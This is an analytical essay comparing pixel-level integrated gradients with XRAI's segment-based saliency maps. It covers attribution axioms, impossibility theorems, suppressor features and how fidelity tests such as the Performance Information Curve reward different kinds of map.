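To show that single pixels are unreliable, Kapishnikov and colleagues propose a property that any attribution method should have, which they call Perturbation-ε. Set one feature $x_i$ to zero and leave all the others as they are. If the output falls by $\Delta y$, the feature's attribution must be at least a certain fraction of the fall:

$$\mathrm{attr}(x_i) \geq \varepsilon\, \Delta y$$

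Perturbation-ε relaxes Sensitivity-n, a stricter property from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017). A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if removing any $n$ features changes the output by exactly the sum of their attributions. With a zero baseline, completeness is the case where $n$ is the total number of features. Perturbation-ε applies to one feature at a time and requires only that its attribution be at least a fraction of the change in output.

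The sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues sounds similar but covers much less, because it applies only when the input and the baseline differ in a single feature. A photograph differs from a black image almost everywhere, so the axiom doesn't apply to that comparison. IG satisfies sensitivity but violates Perturbation-ε. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, it assigns zero attribution to $x_2$, yet setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

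Kapishnikov and colleagues demonstrate the failure by simulating a classifier for an image with two pixels, each with a value from 0 to 255. They fix the classifier's output at 1 when both pixels equal 127, give every other point on a 20 by 20 grid a random output between 0 and 0.5, and interpolate smoothly between the points. At (127, 127), even a small change to either pixel makes the output drop sharply, so both pixels are essential and equally important. They compute IG for many such random functions, and in some of them one of the two pixels gets an attribution of zero.

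This happens because most of the line from the baseline to the input crosses the random part of the function. If the output there rises with $x_1$ and not with $x_2$, integrated gradients attributes the rise to $x_1$. Kapishnikov and colleagues object that behaviour far from the input shouldn't influence the attributions so strongly, especially since a different random start to training could change that behaviour.

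Someone who accepts IG's comparison with a baseline can reply that what happens between the two images matters. A method that used only points near the photograph would have the saturation problem again. The simulation is also an extreme case, with a sharp peak surrounded by random values. It shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens in trained networks.

Perturbation-ε is also a weak requirement for large images. If a function multiplies $n$ features together and every feature equals 1, removing any feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each attribution must be at least $\varepsilon$. By completeness the attributions sum to 1, so $\varepsilon$ can be at most $1/n$. For a common colour image with 150,528 values, this limit is less than seven millionths, so a pixel can meet the requirement and still look like zero on the map.

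### Does the pair add up to 1?

Kapishnikov and colleagues propose combining pixels as a remedy. They state that although the attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unreliable by themselves, their sum is always 1.0. But completeness implies that the sum with a black baseline is $1 - f(0, 0)$, and the black image is one of the grid points with a random output between 0 and 0.5. The sum therefore lies between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Averaging in a white baseline, whose output is also random, doesn't change the range or the average.

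This error matters little, since the sum is still never zero. A more serious problem is that the two pixels are the whole image, so by completeness any credit that $x_2$ loses must go to $x_1$. Completeness doesn't keep credit inside a segment of a photograph, because the segment is only part of the image. Random behaviour along the path leaves a segment's total unchanged if it shifts credit between pixels in that segment, but it makes both totals wrong if it shifts credit from the bird to the branch. The simulation therefore supports adding up attributions only to the extent that the errors stay inside segments.

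### When averaging removes noise

How much an average helps depends on how the errors of different pixels are related. Suppose each pixel's attribution has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors in the segment have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average over $n$ pixels then has standard deviation

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\rho}.$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is zero and a segment of 100 pixels reduces the noise to 10%. With a correlation of only 0.1, the same segment reduces it to 33%, and enlarging the segment to 1,000 pixels only lowers that to 32%.

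IG maps contain variation that averages out over an area. Ancona and colleagues observed that gradient-based maps vary more between nearby pixels than occlusion maps do. In a balloon photograph from Kapishnikov and colleagues, areas with high pixel attributions drop out of the XRAI map because those attributions sum to nearly zero. But summing doesn't remove errors that the pixels in a segment share, such as the zero attributions that a black baseline gives to a black beetle.

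Averaging also weakens the signal if the network uses only part of the segment. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ pixels have an attribution of 1 and the rest 0, with independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. The average signal is $k/n$ and the noise falls to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $k/\sqrt{n}$ times that of a single important pixel, and improves only if $k$ is greater than $\sqrt{n}$. In a segment of 100 pixels, averaging multiplies the ratio by five for a detail of 50 pixels but halves it for a detail of 5.

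Small segments pose the opposite problem. Their averages are noisier, and XRAI picks the highest average among many segments, so a small segment can rank first by chance. If errors are independent, an average over 20 pixels has 22% of the noise of a single pixel, while an average over 2,000 pixels has 2%. The widening in step 2 helps somewhat, since an average over 190 pixels has only 7%.

### From completeness to importance

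Kapishnikov and colleagues also argue that the sum of attributions over a region shows whether the region supports the class. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, adding the cat to an empty image raises the output for "cat" from near 0 to 1.0. Adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6, because the softmax makes the two classes compete. They infer from completeness that the cat's attributions should have a positive sum, the dog's should sum to −0.4, and those of an irrelevant background should sum to nearly zero.

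These numbers depend on the order in which the animals are added. If the dog alone leaves the "cat" output near 0, adding the dog first changes the output by 0 for the dog and 0.6 for the cat, instead of −0.4 and 1.0. IG brightens both animals together. A simple function with the same outputs is $c - 0.4cd$, where $c$ and $d$ are the brightness of the cat and the dog. For this function, IG gives 0.8 to the cat and −0.2 to the dog. These values differ in size from the ones in the argument but have the same signs.

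In other cases the sign changes too. Let $a$ and $b$ be the brightness of two regions, and let the score be

$$f(a, b) = a + 4b - 4ab.$$

For a concrete picture, imagine that the class is "tennis ball", $a$ is a dog and $b$ is a ball. The empty image scores 0. The dog alone scores 1, perhaps because dogs and balls often appear together in the training photographs. The ball alone scores 4, but with the dog next to it the score is only 1, because the dog distracts from the ball. Adding the dog to an empty image therefore raises the score by 1. IG at $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ gives

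$$\mathrm{IG}_a = \int_0^1 (1 - 4\alpha)\, d\alpha = -1, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_b = \int_0^1 (4 - 4\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2.$$

The attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires, but the dog's attribution is negative. The argument from the cat and the dog implies that it should have been +1.

Neither number is a mistake. The dog raises the score by 1 when the ball is absent and lowers it by 3 when the ball is present, and −1 is the average of the two. In general, let $H(u, v)$ be the network's output when a region has brightness $u$ and the rest of the image has brightness $v$, both measured as fractions of the way from the baseline to the photograph. Then

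$$\sum_{i \in s} \mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial H}{\partial u}(\alpha, \alpha)\, d\alpha,$$

$$H(1, 0) - H(0, 0) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial H}{\partial u}(\alpha, 0)\, d\alpha,$$

$$H(1, 1) - H(0, 1) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial H}{\partial u}(\alpha, 1)\, d\alpha.$$

The top line is the region's IG total, the middle line is the effect of adding the region to an empty picture, and the bottom line is the effect of removing it from the full photograph. All three integrate the same rate of change, but the rest of the image is at a different brightness in each. Ancona and colleagues compare occlusion with IG for single features. Occlusion changes one feature while the others keep their final values, whereas IG changes them all together. If the region and its surroundings don't interact, the three quantities are equal and the inference from completeness is sound. Otherwise, the region's IG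 total is an average over many contexts, from a dark image to a fully lit one.

People tend to read an XRAI map as a prediction of what would happen if a region were removed. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* interprets highlighted text near a button to mean that the model would probably stop classifying the button as tappable without that text. This is often a reasonable guess, but it can fail. The tennis ball has an attribution of 2, yet removing it from the full picture leaves the score at 1. A user who wants to know the effect of removal should cover the region and run the network again, which takes little time for a few regions. The result still depends on how much the user covers. In the examples that Ancona and colleagues show, occlusion highlighted the main subject of the photograph only with larger patches.

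### What the theory of groups supports

There is a more theoretical argument for scoring groups, which starts from the same interactions. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study networks whose prediction is by design a weighted sum of terms, each of which depends on one subset of the features. They ask how well such a sum can predict the effect of removing or inserting features. If group $G_j$ contributes $\alpha_j$, the deletion error for a set of features $S$ is the gap between the true fall in output and the total contribution of all the groups that lose a member:

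$$\Big|\, f(x) - f(x_{\neg S}) - \sum_{j:\, G_j \cap S \neq \emptyset} \alpha_j \,\Big|$$

Here $x_{\neg S}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to zero. The insertion error works the same way for features added to an empty input, except that a group counts only when all its members are present.

For $f = x_1 x_2$ with both features equal to 1, deleting either feature, or both, lowers the output by 1. To match these drops exactly, scores for single features would have to satisfy $\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2 = 1$ and $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$, which is impossible. The smallest total error over the three deletions is 1. IG reaches this minimum by giving each feature one half, so no other way of scoring single features does better here. Scoring both features as one group with a contribution of 1 gives zero error.

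You et al. prove more generally that, for any polynomial, groups that match the sets of features multiplied together achieve zero insertion and deletion error. For attributions to single features, they calculate lower bounds on the total error with up to 20 features and conjecture that these bounds grow exponentially. The impossibility for single features is real, but the exponential growth comes mostly from counting more subsets, because the total runs over every subset of the features and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. In their fitted curve for deletion, each extra feature multiplies the total error by about 1.94, so the average error per deletion falls slightly.

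The theorem also doesn't justify adding up pixel attributions over the correct groups. For $x_1 x_2 + x_2 x_3$ with all three features equal to 1, the correct groups are $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{2, 3\}$, and each contributes 1. IG gives the features 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the attributions in each group add up to 1.5. This is too high because both groups count the full attribution of $x_2$, which includes its share of both products. Running the function on each group alone gives the correct contribution.

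You and colleagues' system, Sum-of-Parts, does this. It learns to select up to 20 groups, each with 20% of the image's patches, runs the original network on each group with the rest blanked out, and adds up the outputs with learned weights. The groups needn't be connected, so one could contain a bird's beak and its feet. The results also support using several groups, since the error rate was 6 percentage points higher with two groups than with five, though more than five brought little improvement. The drawback is that the explanation describes the converted model, which is less accurate than the original network. On a set of ImageNet photographs, the converted model misclassified 26.7% and the original 9.7%. XRAI doesn't change the network, which is a large practical advantage, but its groups, unlike those in Sum-of-Parts, have no connection to what the network multiplies together.

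### Segments that ignore the network

That missing connection is the main objection to XRAI. XRAI splits a pattern that crosses a colour boundary, even if the network relies on it, and may spread the credit over a whole uniformly coloured object when the network uses only one part.

Kapishnikov and colleagues anticipate part of this by segmenting the image at six scales, so that the result won't depend on one setting or on the quality of one segmentation. They point out that XRAI built up its goldfinch from many segments. Using several scales helps when a single segmentation is too coarse or too fine. But all six segmentations use the same criterion, so they may all miss a boundary with no change in colour, such as the outline of a white dog against snow. The outlines also don't depend on what the network has learned, so even poor attributions can produce neat shapes.

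In *SWAG*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues tested how much better segments could be if the network was used to help draw them. SWAG stands for "superpixels weighted by average gradients", and a superpixel is a small segment. The basic method divides the image into about 300 superpixels and scores each by its average gradient. It computes the gradients with guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass. SWAG needs only one forward and one backward pass, and took 0.12 seconds per image on VGG-16, compared with 31 seconds for XRAI.

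SWAG's speed comes with weaker theoretical support. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that guided backpropagation violates the sensitivity axiom. SWAG also takes absolute values before averaging, so positive and negative gradients can't cancel. As a result, noise raises the average of every segment, and the map doesn't show whether an object supports the class, as a cat might, or counts against it, as a dog might.

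SWAG's more useful contribution is the comparison of segments. The usual superpixel algorithm, SLIC, assigns each pixel to a nearby cluster of similar colour. Hartley and colleagues added a third term to its measure of distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\Big(\frac{d_c}{w_c}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{d_s}{w_s}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{d_g}{w_g}\Big)^2}$$

The terms measure the difference in colour, the distance across the image, and the difference in gradient, and the $w$'s are their weights. Another version leaves out colour. They then ran the usual fidelity test, which blanks out the highest-ranked pixels first, and where a lower score means a better ranking. They repeated the test with LIME, which hides random combinations of segments, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the results. The table gives the scores on ImageNet.

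| What determines the segments | SWAG, VGG-16 | SWAG, ResNet-50 | LIME, VGG-16 | LIME, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| Colour and gradient | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Gradient only | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.082 | 0.099 |

The scores improve in every column as gradients replace colour in the segmentation. For SWAG this is partly circular, because it uses the same gradients to draw the segments and to score them. Grouping pixels with similar gradients brings the map closer to the original pixel map, which did best on this test, at 0.051 for VGG-16 and 0.074 for ResNet-50. The LIME results are stronger evidence, because LIME scores segments by running the network rather than by averaging gradients. They suggest that segmenting by colour alone loses some information.

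The methods ranked differently in a second test. Hartley and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels from all the images in a dataset, trained a new network on what was left, and measured its accuracy. A lower score again means that the removed pixels held more of the useful information. On photographs of birds, the pixel map scored 0.231 and SWAG with ordinary colour segments scored 0.173. On photographs of dogs they scored 0.435 and 0.320, and the pixel map did worse than ranking pixels by their distance from the centre (0.393). Averaging the same gradients over segments produced a much better ranking on both datasets. One likely explanation is that a new network can recover most of the information in scattered pixels from their neighbours, but not the information in a whole segment. The source of the segments hardly mattered in this test. Segments based on both colour and gradient scored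 0.172 on birds and 0.319 on dogs, and those based on the gradient alone scored 0.179 and 0.324.

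## The case for distrusting both kinds of map

Hartley and colleagues' two tests gave conflicting results on whether pixels or segments do better. Some researchers would say that the choice matters less than whether either kind of map lets users answer the question they have in mind, and that often neither does.

Users want explanations to answer different questions. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a regulator who wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects a hiring model, a physician who wants to know whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer who wants to know which features a model uses so that they can remove the rest. They argue that no current method serves all three, because researchers usually design an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. They accept axioms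 such as sensitivity as sanity checks, but these axioms don't define what makes an explanation correct or what anyone may conclude from one.

### Two networks with the same map

The best-known result on this side comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024), which proves that any complete and linear attribution method can fail to improve on random guessing when used to infer how a network behaves. The result applies to IG and to SHAP, a popular method that, like Shapley–Shubik, averages over orders of features.

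A network with a single input pixel is enough to show the idea. Let brightness run from 0 for black to 1 for white, let the pixel's value be 0.5, and compare two networks:

$$f(x) = x$$

$$g(x) = 4x - 6\max(0,\ x - 0.25) + 3.75\max(0,\ x - 0.6)$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ both output 0 for a black pixel, 0.5 for the actual pixel and 1 for a white one. With a black baseline, completeness forces IG to attribute 0.5 to the pixel in both networks. But making the pixel slightly brighter raises $f$ and lowers $g$.

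Suppose someone uses the map to decide whether brightening the pixel would raise the score. Any rule based on the map alone must treat $f$ and $g$ alike. If the rule answers "yes" with probability $p$, it is right about $f$ with probability $p$ and wrong about $g$ with the same probability. Its hit rate equals its false-alarm rate, as a weighted coin's would. In the theorem, "no better than random guessing" means that, for the least favourable networks in the class, the hit rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate.

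The theorem requires a moderately rich class of models. For a network that behaves one way near the image, the class must also contain a network that behaves the opposite way there and compensates further away, so that both produce the same attributions. Linear models don't meet this condition. If $f(x) = wx$, the attribution is $w(x - x')$, so a user who knows the model is linear can divide by $x - x'$ to recover the slope exactly. Neural networks meet the condition easily, since $g$ has only two bends and three ReLUs can compute it.

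Completeness alone causes the failure in this example, so Guided IG, which is complete but not linear, fails too. Plain gradients aren't complete, and they give exactly the right values here, 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$, though saturation is still a problem for them. Neither method is better in general, because the slope at the image and the difference from a black image are different quantities.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to two common uses of maps: finding spurious features, such as the snow behind a husky, and algorithmic recourse, or finding a change to the input that would change the decision. The theorem doesn't show how often trained networks behave like $f$ and $g$, but the paper's tests on image classifiers also gave near-chance results, so the problem probably isn't confined to contrived functions.

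### Do segments escape?

XRAI's segment scores are neither complete nor linear, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them. But XRAI computes its map from two IG maps and the photograph, and its segmentation doesn't depend on the network, so two networks with the same IG maps get the same XRAI map. The networks $f$ and $g$ agree at white as well as at black, so the second baseline doesn't distinguish them either. Averaging may make the information in a pixel map easier to see, but it can't add information.

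One might hope that segments at least answer questions about segments. The earlier example with a dog, $a$, and a tennis ball, $b$, shows that they needn't. Compare these two networks for the class "tennis ball":

$$f(a, b) = a + 4b - 4ab, \qquad h(a, b) = -3a + 4ab$$

Both models output 1 for the full picture and 0 for the empty one, and IG gives −1 to the dog and 2 to the ball in both. Removing the dog raises the first model's score from 1 to 4 and lowers the second's from 1 to 0. Someone with only the segment totals couldn't tell which would happen. In an appendix, Bilodeau and colleagues extend their theorem to groups of features.

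Segment attributions can be trusted when the question and the class of models are narrow enough. If a region doesn't interact with its surroundings, its IG total matches the effect of removing it, however much the pixels inside it interact with each other. The IG value of a single pixel in that region may not match the effect of removing that pixel. Larger regions have fewer interactions crossing their boundaries, but their totals give less information about location.

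Areas have a clearer advantage under a different theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Suppose that two features carry nearly the same information, and that two equally good models rely on them to different degrees. A faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each model, but a stable ranking must use the same order for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unordered, which makes it incomplete.

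The paper's remedy, DASH, averages attributions over many trained models and accepts ties among correlated features. XRAI also accepts ties, but with a single model, since it doesn't rank pixels added in the same round, and neighbouring pixels are usually correlated. This helps only when the correlated features lie in the same segment. If wolves nearly always appear on snow, one network may rely on the wolf and an equally accurate one on the snow, so ranking the two segments leads to the same contradiction.

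### Important to the model but unrelated to the answer

Haufe and colleagues' objection would apply even to a map that described the network perfectly. In one of their examples, the target is $Y$ and the model has two input features. $X_2$ is a disturbance unrelated to $Y$, and $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best model adds the two features, which cancels the disturbance and recovers $Y$. When $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 3$, $X_1$ is −2, and IG with a baseline of zero attributes −2 to $X_1$ and 3 to $X_2$. The only positive attribution therefore goes to $X_2$, which by itself carries no information about $Y$.

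Statisticians call a feature like $X_2$ a suppressor. In photographs, lighting or weather could be one. If a network used a patch of sky to correct for the light, IG could mark the sky and XRAI could rank it highly. Averaging over the patch wouldn't help, because all its pixels have the same role. The attributions would correctly describe the network's arithmetic, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the sky is evidence for the class. A regulator could make the same mistake with the hiring model, because a large attribution to sex may mean either that the model discriminates or that it is removing the influence of sex from another feature.

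The usual fidelity tests don't catch this error. Removing $X_2$ makes the predictions worse, so a method that highlights it appears faithful.

### Metrics that disagree

If theory can't settle which map is better, measurement may not settle it either. Deng and colleagues observe that researchers accept none of the existing evaluation strategies as objective, and that different strategies often lead to very different conclusions. Two recent benchmarks, which both include IG but not XRAI, show how large the disagreement is.

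In *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction*, Ma, Madzia-Madzou and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on 24 metrics. They trained a three-dimensional network on scans from 488 cancer patients to predict how long a patient would live without the cancer returning, then made maps for another 163 patients. Ten metrics measured faithfulness, five robustness to small disturbances, three conciseness, and six plausibility, which here means agreement with relevant anatomy such as the tumour. They ranked the methods on each metric from 1 (best) to 13 (worst), then averaged the ranks within each group of metrics. The table shows six of the methods, including Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM.

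| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Conciseness | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 4.7 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 4.7 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Score-CAM | 4.5 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.7 | 5.0 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| Expected gradients | 7.7 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| Plain gradients | 8.4 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 4.7 |

IG had the best average rank of the 13 methods for plausibility and the worst for robustness. Ma and colleagues conclude that IG and DeepLIFT gave the most faithful and plausible explanations. DeepLIFT did as well as IG on faithfulness despite failing the axiom of implementation invariance, so the axioms didn't predict the result.

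The faithfulness ranking is weaker evidence than it appears because the ten metrics hardly agree with each other. IG's rank across the metrics had a standard deviation of 4.1, and every method had one of at least 3.5. Ranks drawn at random from 1 to 13 would have a standard deviation of about 3.7. If the metrics are independent, an average of ten such ranks has a standard error of about 1.3, which is larger than the gap in average rank between Score-CAM, which came first, and Grad-CAM.

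The plausibility scores also have a problem. The network's input was the average of the two kinds of scan and the tumour outline itself, so it already contained the shape that a plausible map should show. The three methods with the best plausibility, IG, DeepLIFT and gradient times input, all multiply by a pixel's distance from a baseline, which favours bright areas. Their maps may therefore match the tumour as much because of the input as because of what the network computes.

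*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026 XAI4CV workshop on explainable computer vision) criticises the common practice of choosing one method and applying it everywhere without validation. The study tested 11 methods with six metrics on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images, using a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and two transformers, ViT-Base and CLIP. The best method overall was SmoothGrad on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. The two transformers share a basic architecture but differ in their training. On eye images, SmoothGrad had the best average rank of the 11 methods on ResNet-50 (2.33) and the second worst on ViT-Base (7.58).

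The most worrying result for IG comes from a comparison with a control that integrates gradients along random directions, which Kowsar and colleagues included as a lower bound. On ImageNet, IG beat the control easily, with an average rank of 5.50 against 10.33 on ResNet-50. On medical images the gap was often small, and IG ranked behind the control in three of the fifteen combinations of network and medical field. A good result on everyday photographs is therefore poor evidence about medical images. The comparison doesn't show that IG is useless in medicine, because most of the medical images were small originals that the researchers enlarged, and the ranks average six metrics that measure different things.

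A single method could also score well on one metric and poorly on another. On ResNet-50, occlusion did well at picking out regions that let the network recognise a blurred image (0.624), but poorly at restoring the network's confidence pixel by pixel (0.248, against 0.630 for Grad-CAM). Researchers also don't agree on what some of the metrics measure. Kowsar and colleagues describe one as a faithfulness metric in their review of earlier work but count it as a localization metric in their own experiments.

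### What the sceptics recommend

A doctor who wants to know where a lesion is can use a detector, a network that learns to mark lesions from outlined examples, instead of a saliency map. Arun and colleagues recommend a detector after their chest X-ray trial. Experts must spend time outlining the training examples, though. A detector also doesn't show why a separate classifier reached its diagnosis, so it can replace a saliency map only for users who want the location.

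Sceptics advise anyone who wants to know what caused a prediction to change the input and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues found that once someone has defined the task, evaluating the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. One extra run at a brightness of 0.51 distinguishes the two one-pixel networks, since $f$ gives 0.51 and $g$ gives 0.48. Covering the dog distinguishes the other pair. An IG map with 50 steps takes 50 gradient computations and XRAI takes twice as many, so a user could test at least 50 regions directly with the computation that either map requires.

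The user still has to decide what to put in place of the dog, which is the same problem as choosing a baseline. Trying many replacements helps. With 100 chosen at random, the estimated share that lower the score has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. But even a perfect experiment of this kind only shows what affects the model's output, which may not affect the real outcome. In the suppressor example, changing $X_2$ while holding $X_1$ fixed changes the output, although $X_2$ has no influence on $Y$.

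A more radical option is to build the explanation into the model. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe the usual view that such models explain themselves more faithfully but may predict less accurately. Sum-of-Parts, developed by You and colleagues, has both traits. It also explains only how groups of input features contribute to a prediction, because the network that scores each group is as opaque as before.

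Haufe and colleagues doubt that there is a simple trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Even the weights of their simple two-feature linear model mislead anyone who doesn't know how $X_1$ and $X_2$ are related. They recommend stating the question formally, designing a method for it, and testing the method on data where the right answer is known. One such method, Pattern, relates a linear model to each feature separately and correctly gives suppressors no importance. Its extensions to nonlinear models are recent and untested against XRAI.

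### The defenders' reply

Defenders of saliency maps can accept the theorem and still use the maps as a source of hypotheses. If a map highlights snow, the user can cover the snow and run the network again to test whether it relies on it. Covering each pixel of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph separately would take 50,176 runs, and testing every combination of even 20 regions would take about a million. A map that narrows the search to a few candidates is useful even if some of them are wrong. Deng and colleagues list cases where attributions have helped researchers search for shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors, study how molecules' structure affects their activity, and form mathematical conjectures.

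The theorem also doesn't rule out success on particular networks. It compares the worst cases in a large class of networks, and training doesn't pick networks at random from it. If trained networks rarely bend as $g$ does between the black image and the photograph, attributions may be a good guide to their behaviour. Attributions may also be able to answer narrower questions, such as how much of the score comes from a region that acts independently of the rest.

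*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes a middle position. It argues that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that trustworthy use requires reporting them with the map. For IG, these would include the baseline and the path. For XRAI, they would also include the segmentation settings and the rule for ranking segments. Reporting them would help readers interpret a map, but it wouldn't tell them whether the assumptions suit the network.

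The defenders' reply is convincing for an engineer who goes on to test the hypothesis, but much less convincing for a doctor who sees one map beside one diagnosis and cannot test it by covering part of the scan. The reply also depends on maps suggesting better hypotheses than sources that take less effort, which researchers could check.

An experiment to test the maps would fix a question in advance, such as whether covering a given region changes the predicted class, and compare the answers that people or simple rules infer from IG and XRAI maps with the results of running the network. It should also include guesses made without the network, for instance from the edges in the photograph, and direct tests that use the same amount of computation as the maps. If the maps' hit rates stayed close to their false-alarm rates across many trained networks, the sceptics would be right in practice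 as well as in theory. The defenders would be right if the maps did clearly better than the guesses and found the important regions with fewer runs than direct testing. The gap between IG and XRAI would show how much the choice between pixels and areas matters.

Checking whether a map answers questions about the world correctly requires images with known answers. Haufe and colleagues point to brain scans with artificial lesions, where it is known which pixels are related to the label. Adding a suppressor to such images, for example a change in brightness that affects the lesion and its surroundings alike, would show whether either map can distinguish pixels that carry evidence about the label from pixels the model uses only to correct for the brightness.

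## What fidelity tests show, and what they reward

Few researchers have tested saliency maps on images with known answers. Most of the evidence on integrated gradients and XRAI comes from fidelity tests, which hide or reveal parts of a photograph in the order a map ranks them. Whether a map of scattered dots or one of solid patches scores higher depends partly on what replaces the hidden pixels and how the test counts the revealed ones.

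### The test that came with XRAI

Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced XRAI together with a new fidelity test, the Performance Information Curve (PIC). It has five steps:

1. Blur the whole photograph heavily.
2. Restore the pixels that the map ranks highest, for example the top 5%.
3. Save the result in WebP, a lossless image format, and divide the file size by that of the original. This ratio is a rough estimate of how much information the part-blurred image contains.
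4. Run the network on the part-blurred image and record how well it does.
5. Repeat with larger shares of the pixels and with many photographs, group the results by file-size ratio, and plot the performance of each group.

The test has two versions. The Accuracy Information Curve (AIC) plots the share of images that the network classifies correctly. The Softmax Information Curve (SIC) plots the median of $F(B)/F(x)$, where $B$ is the partly blurred image and $F$ is the softmax output for the original class. The score is the area under the curve, which is large if the network's output recovers with little information. The test starts from a blurred image because the sharp border of a black mask can itself change the prediction.

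The table gives the 2019 results on ImageNet photographs. The edge detector ranks pixels by contrast and makes no use of the network.

| Method | ResNet-50 SIC | ResNet-50 AIC | Inception SIC | Inception AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.638 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 |
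| IG, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 |
| Plain gradients | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 |
| Random pixels | 0.445 | 0.473 | 0.278 | 0.401 |

XRAI scored highest on Inception. On ResNet-50 it tied with Grad-CAM on AIC and scored lower on SIC, although Kapishnikov and colleagues write in a figure caption that XRAI outperforms all other methods. Both methods scored far higher than every version of IG.

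With a black baseline, IG did no better on ResNet-50 than plain gradients, and the edge detector beat IG on AIC. This result counts against IG, but it also raises doubts about the test, because the edge detector ranks by contrast and uses no information about what the network learned. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that the edge detector does well mainly when one object fills most of the picture, because most edges then belong to that object.

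XRAI's lead was clearer on localization, which was measured against human outlines of the objects. Its AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.836, compared with 0.742 for Grad-CAM and 0.729 for the best version of IG, which used black and white baselines. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that the methods come out in a similar order on both kinds of test, and propose using PICs as a stand-in for localization when nobody has drawn outlines. But XRAI's segments follow the edges in the photograph, so its maps should fit object outlines fairly well whatever the network relies on. If PIC scores closely tracked localization, they might partly measure that fit too. The match is far from exact, though, since random baselines raised IG's SIC on ResNet-50 by 0.108 over a black baseline and left its localization AUC almost unchanged (0.709 and 0.710).

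### Counting pixels or counting bytes

The choice of horizontal axis matters most in this test when comparing IG with XRAI. Kapishnikov and colleagues decided against using the restored area, the obvious choice, because it heavily penalizes methods that produce connected regions. A few thousand dots scattered over a whole cat can suggest its shape, while a patch with the same number of pixels may show only fur. The researchers add that people find cluttered pictures harder to understand, and that pixels on an edge convey more than pixels in a smooth region.

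Measuring by file size favours the connected map. A lossless compressor typically predicts each pixel from its neighbours and stores the error, so the file needs extra bytes wherever the image switches between sharp and blurred. A square patch of 2,500 pixels has 200 pixel sides along its border, while 2,500 isolated pixels have 10,000.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a photograph has 50,000 pixels, and a compressor that reads along the rows uses 1 bit for a blurred pixel, 3 bits for a sharp one, and 6 bits for any pixel right after a switch between the two. The original takes 150,000 bits. With the square patch restored, the image takes 55,400 bits, a ratio of 0.37. With 2,500 isolated pixels restored, it takes 75,000 bits, a ratio of 0.50. Now suppose the scattered map is better, because the network recovers with only 1,250 of its pixels but needs all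 2,500 pixels of the patch. The scattered map's ratio is then 0.42, so it still ranks below the patch by file size even though it needs half the area.

I don't think either axis is neutral.

Measuring by area gives a pixel of blank wall the same weight as a pixel of a cat's eye. Measuring by file size adds bytes for the borders the test creates between sharp and blurred pixels, which contain no information about the cat. XRAI's maps are easier to read, which is a good reason to prefer them but isn't evidence that they are more faithful to the network.

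Later papers have tried other axes. *IDGI* (2023), which proposes a way to remove noise from IG, uses the structural similarity between the partly blurred image and the original. This spreads the test images more evenly along the axis than file size does and gives smoother curves. *Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients* (2022) uses the entropy of the image's grey levels. If that is the usual entropy of a brightness histogram, it ignores where the pixels lie, so the extra borders around scattered pixels would not add to it. A lead for XRAI that held on several of these axes would be more convincing than a lead on file size alone.

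### The missing control

The 2019 comparison also leaves open two explanations for XRAI's lead over IG. Averaging may remove noise from the attributions, so that XRAI ranks the right parts of the picture first. Or restoring whole pieces of an object may help the network however they were chosen.

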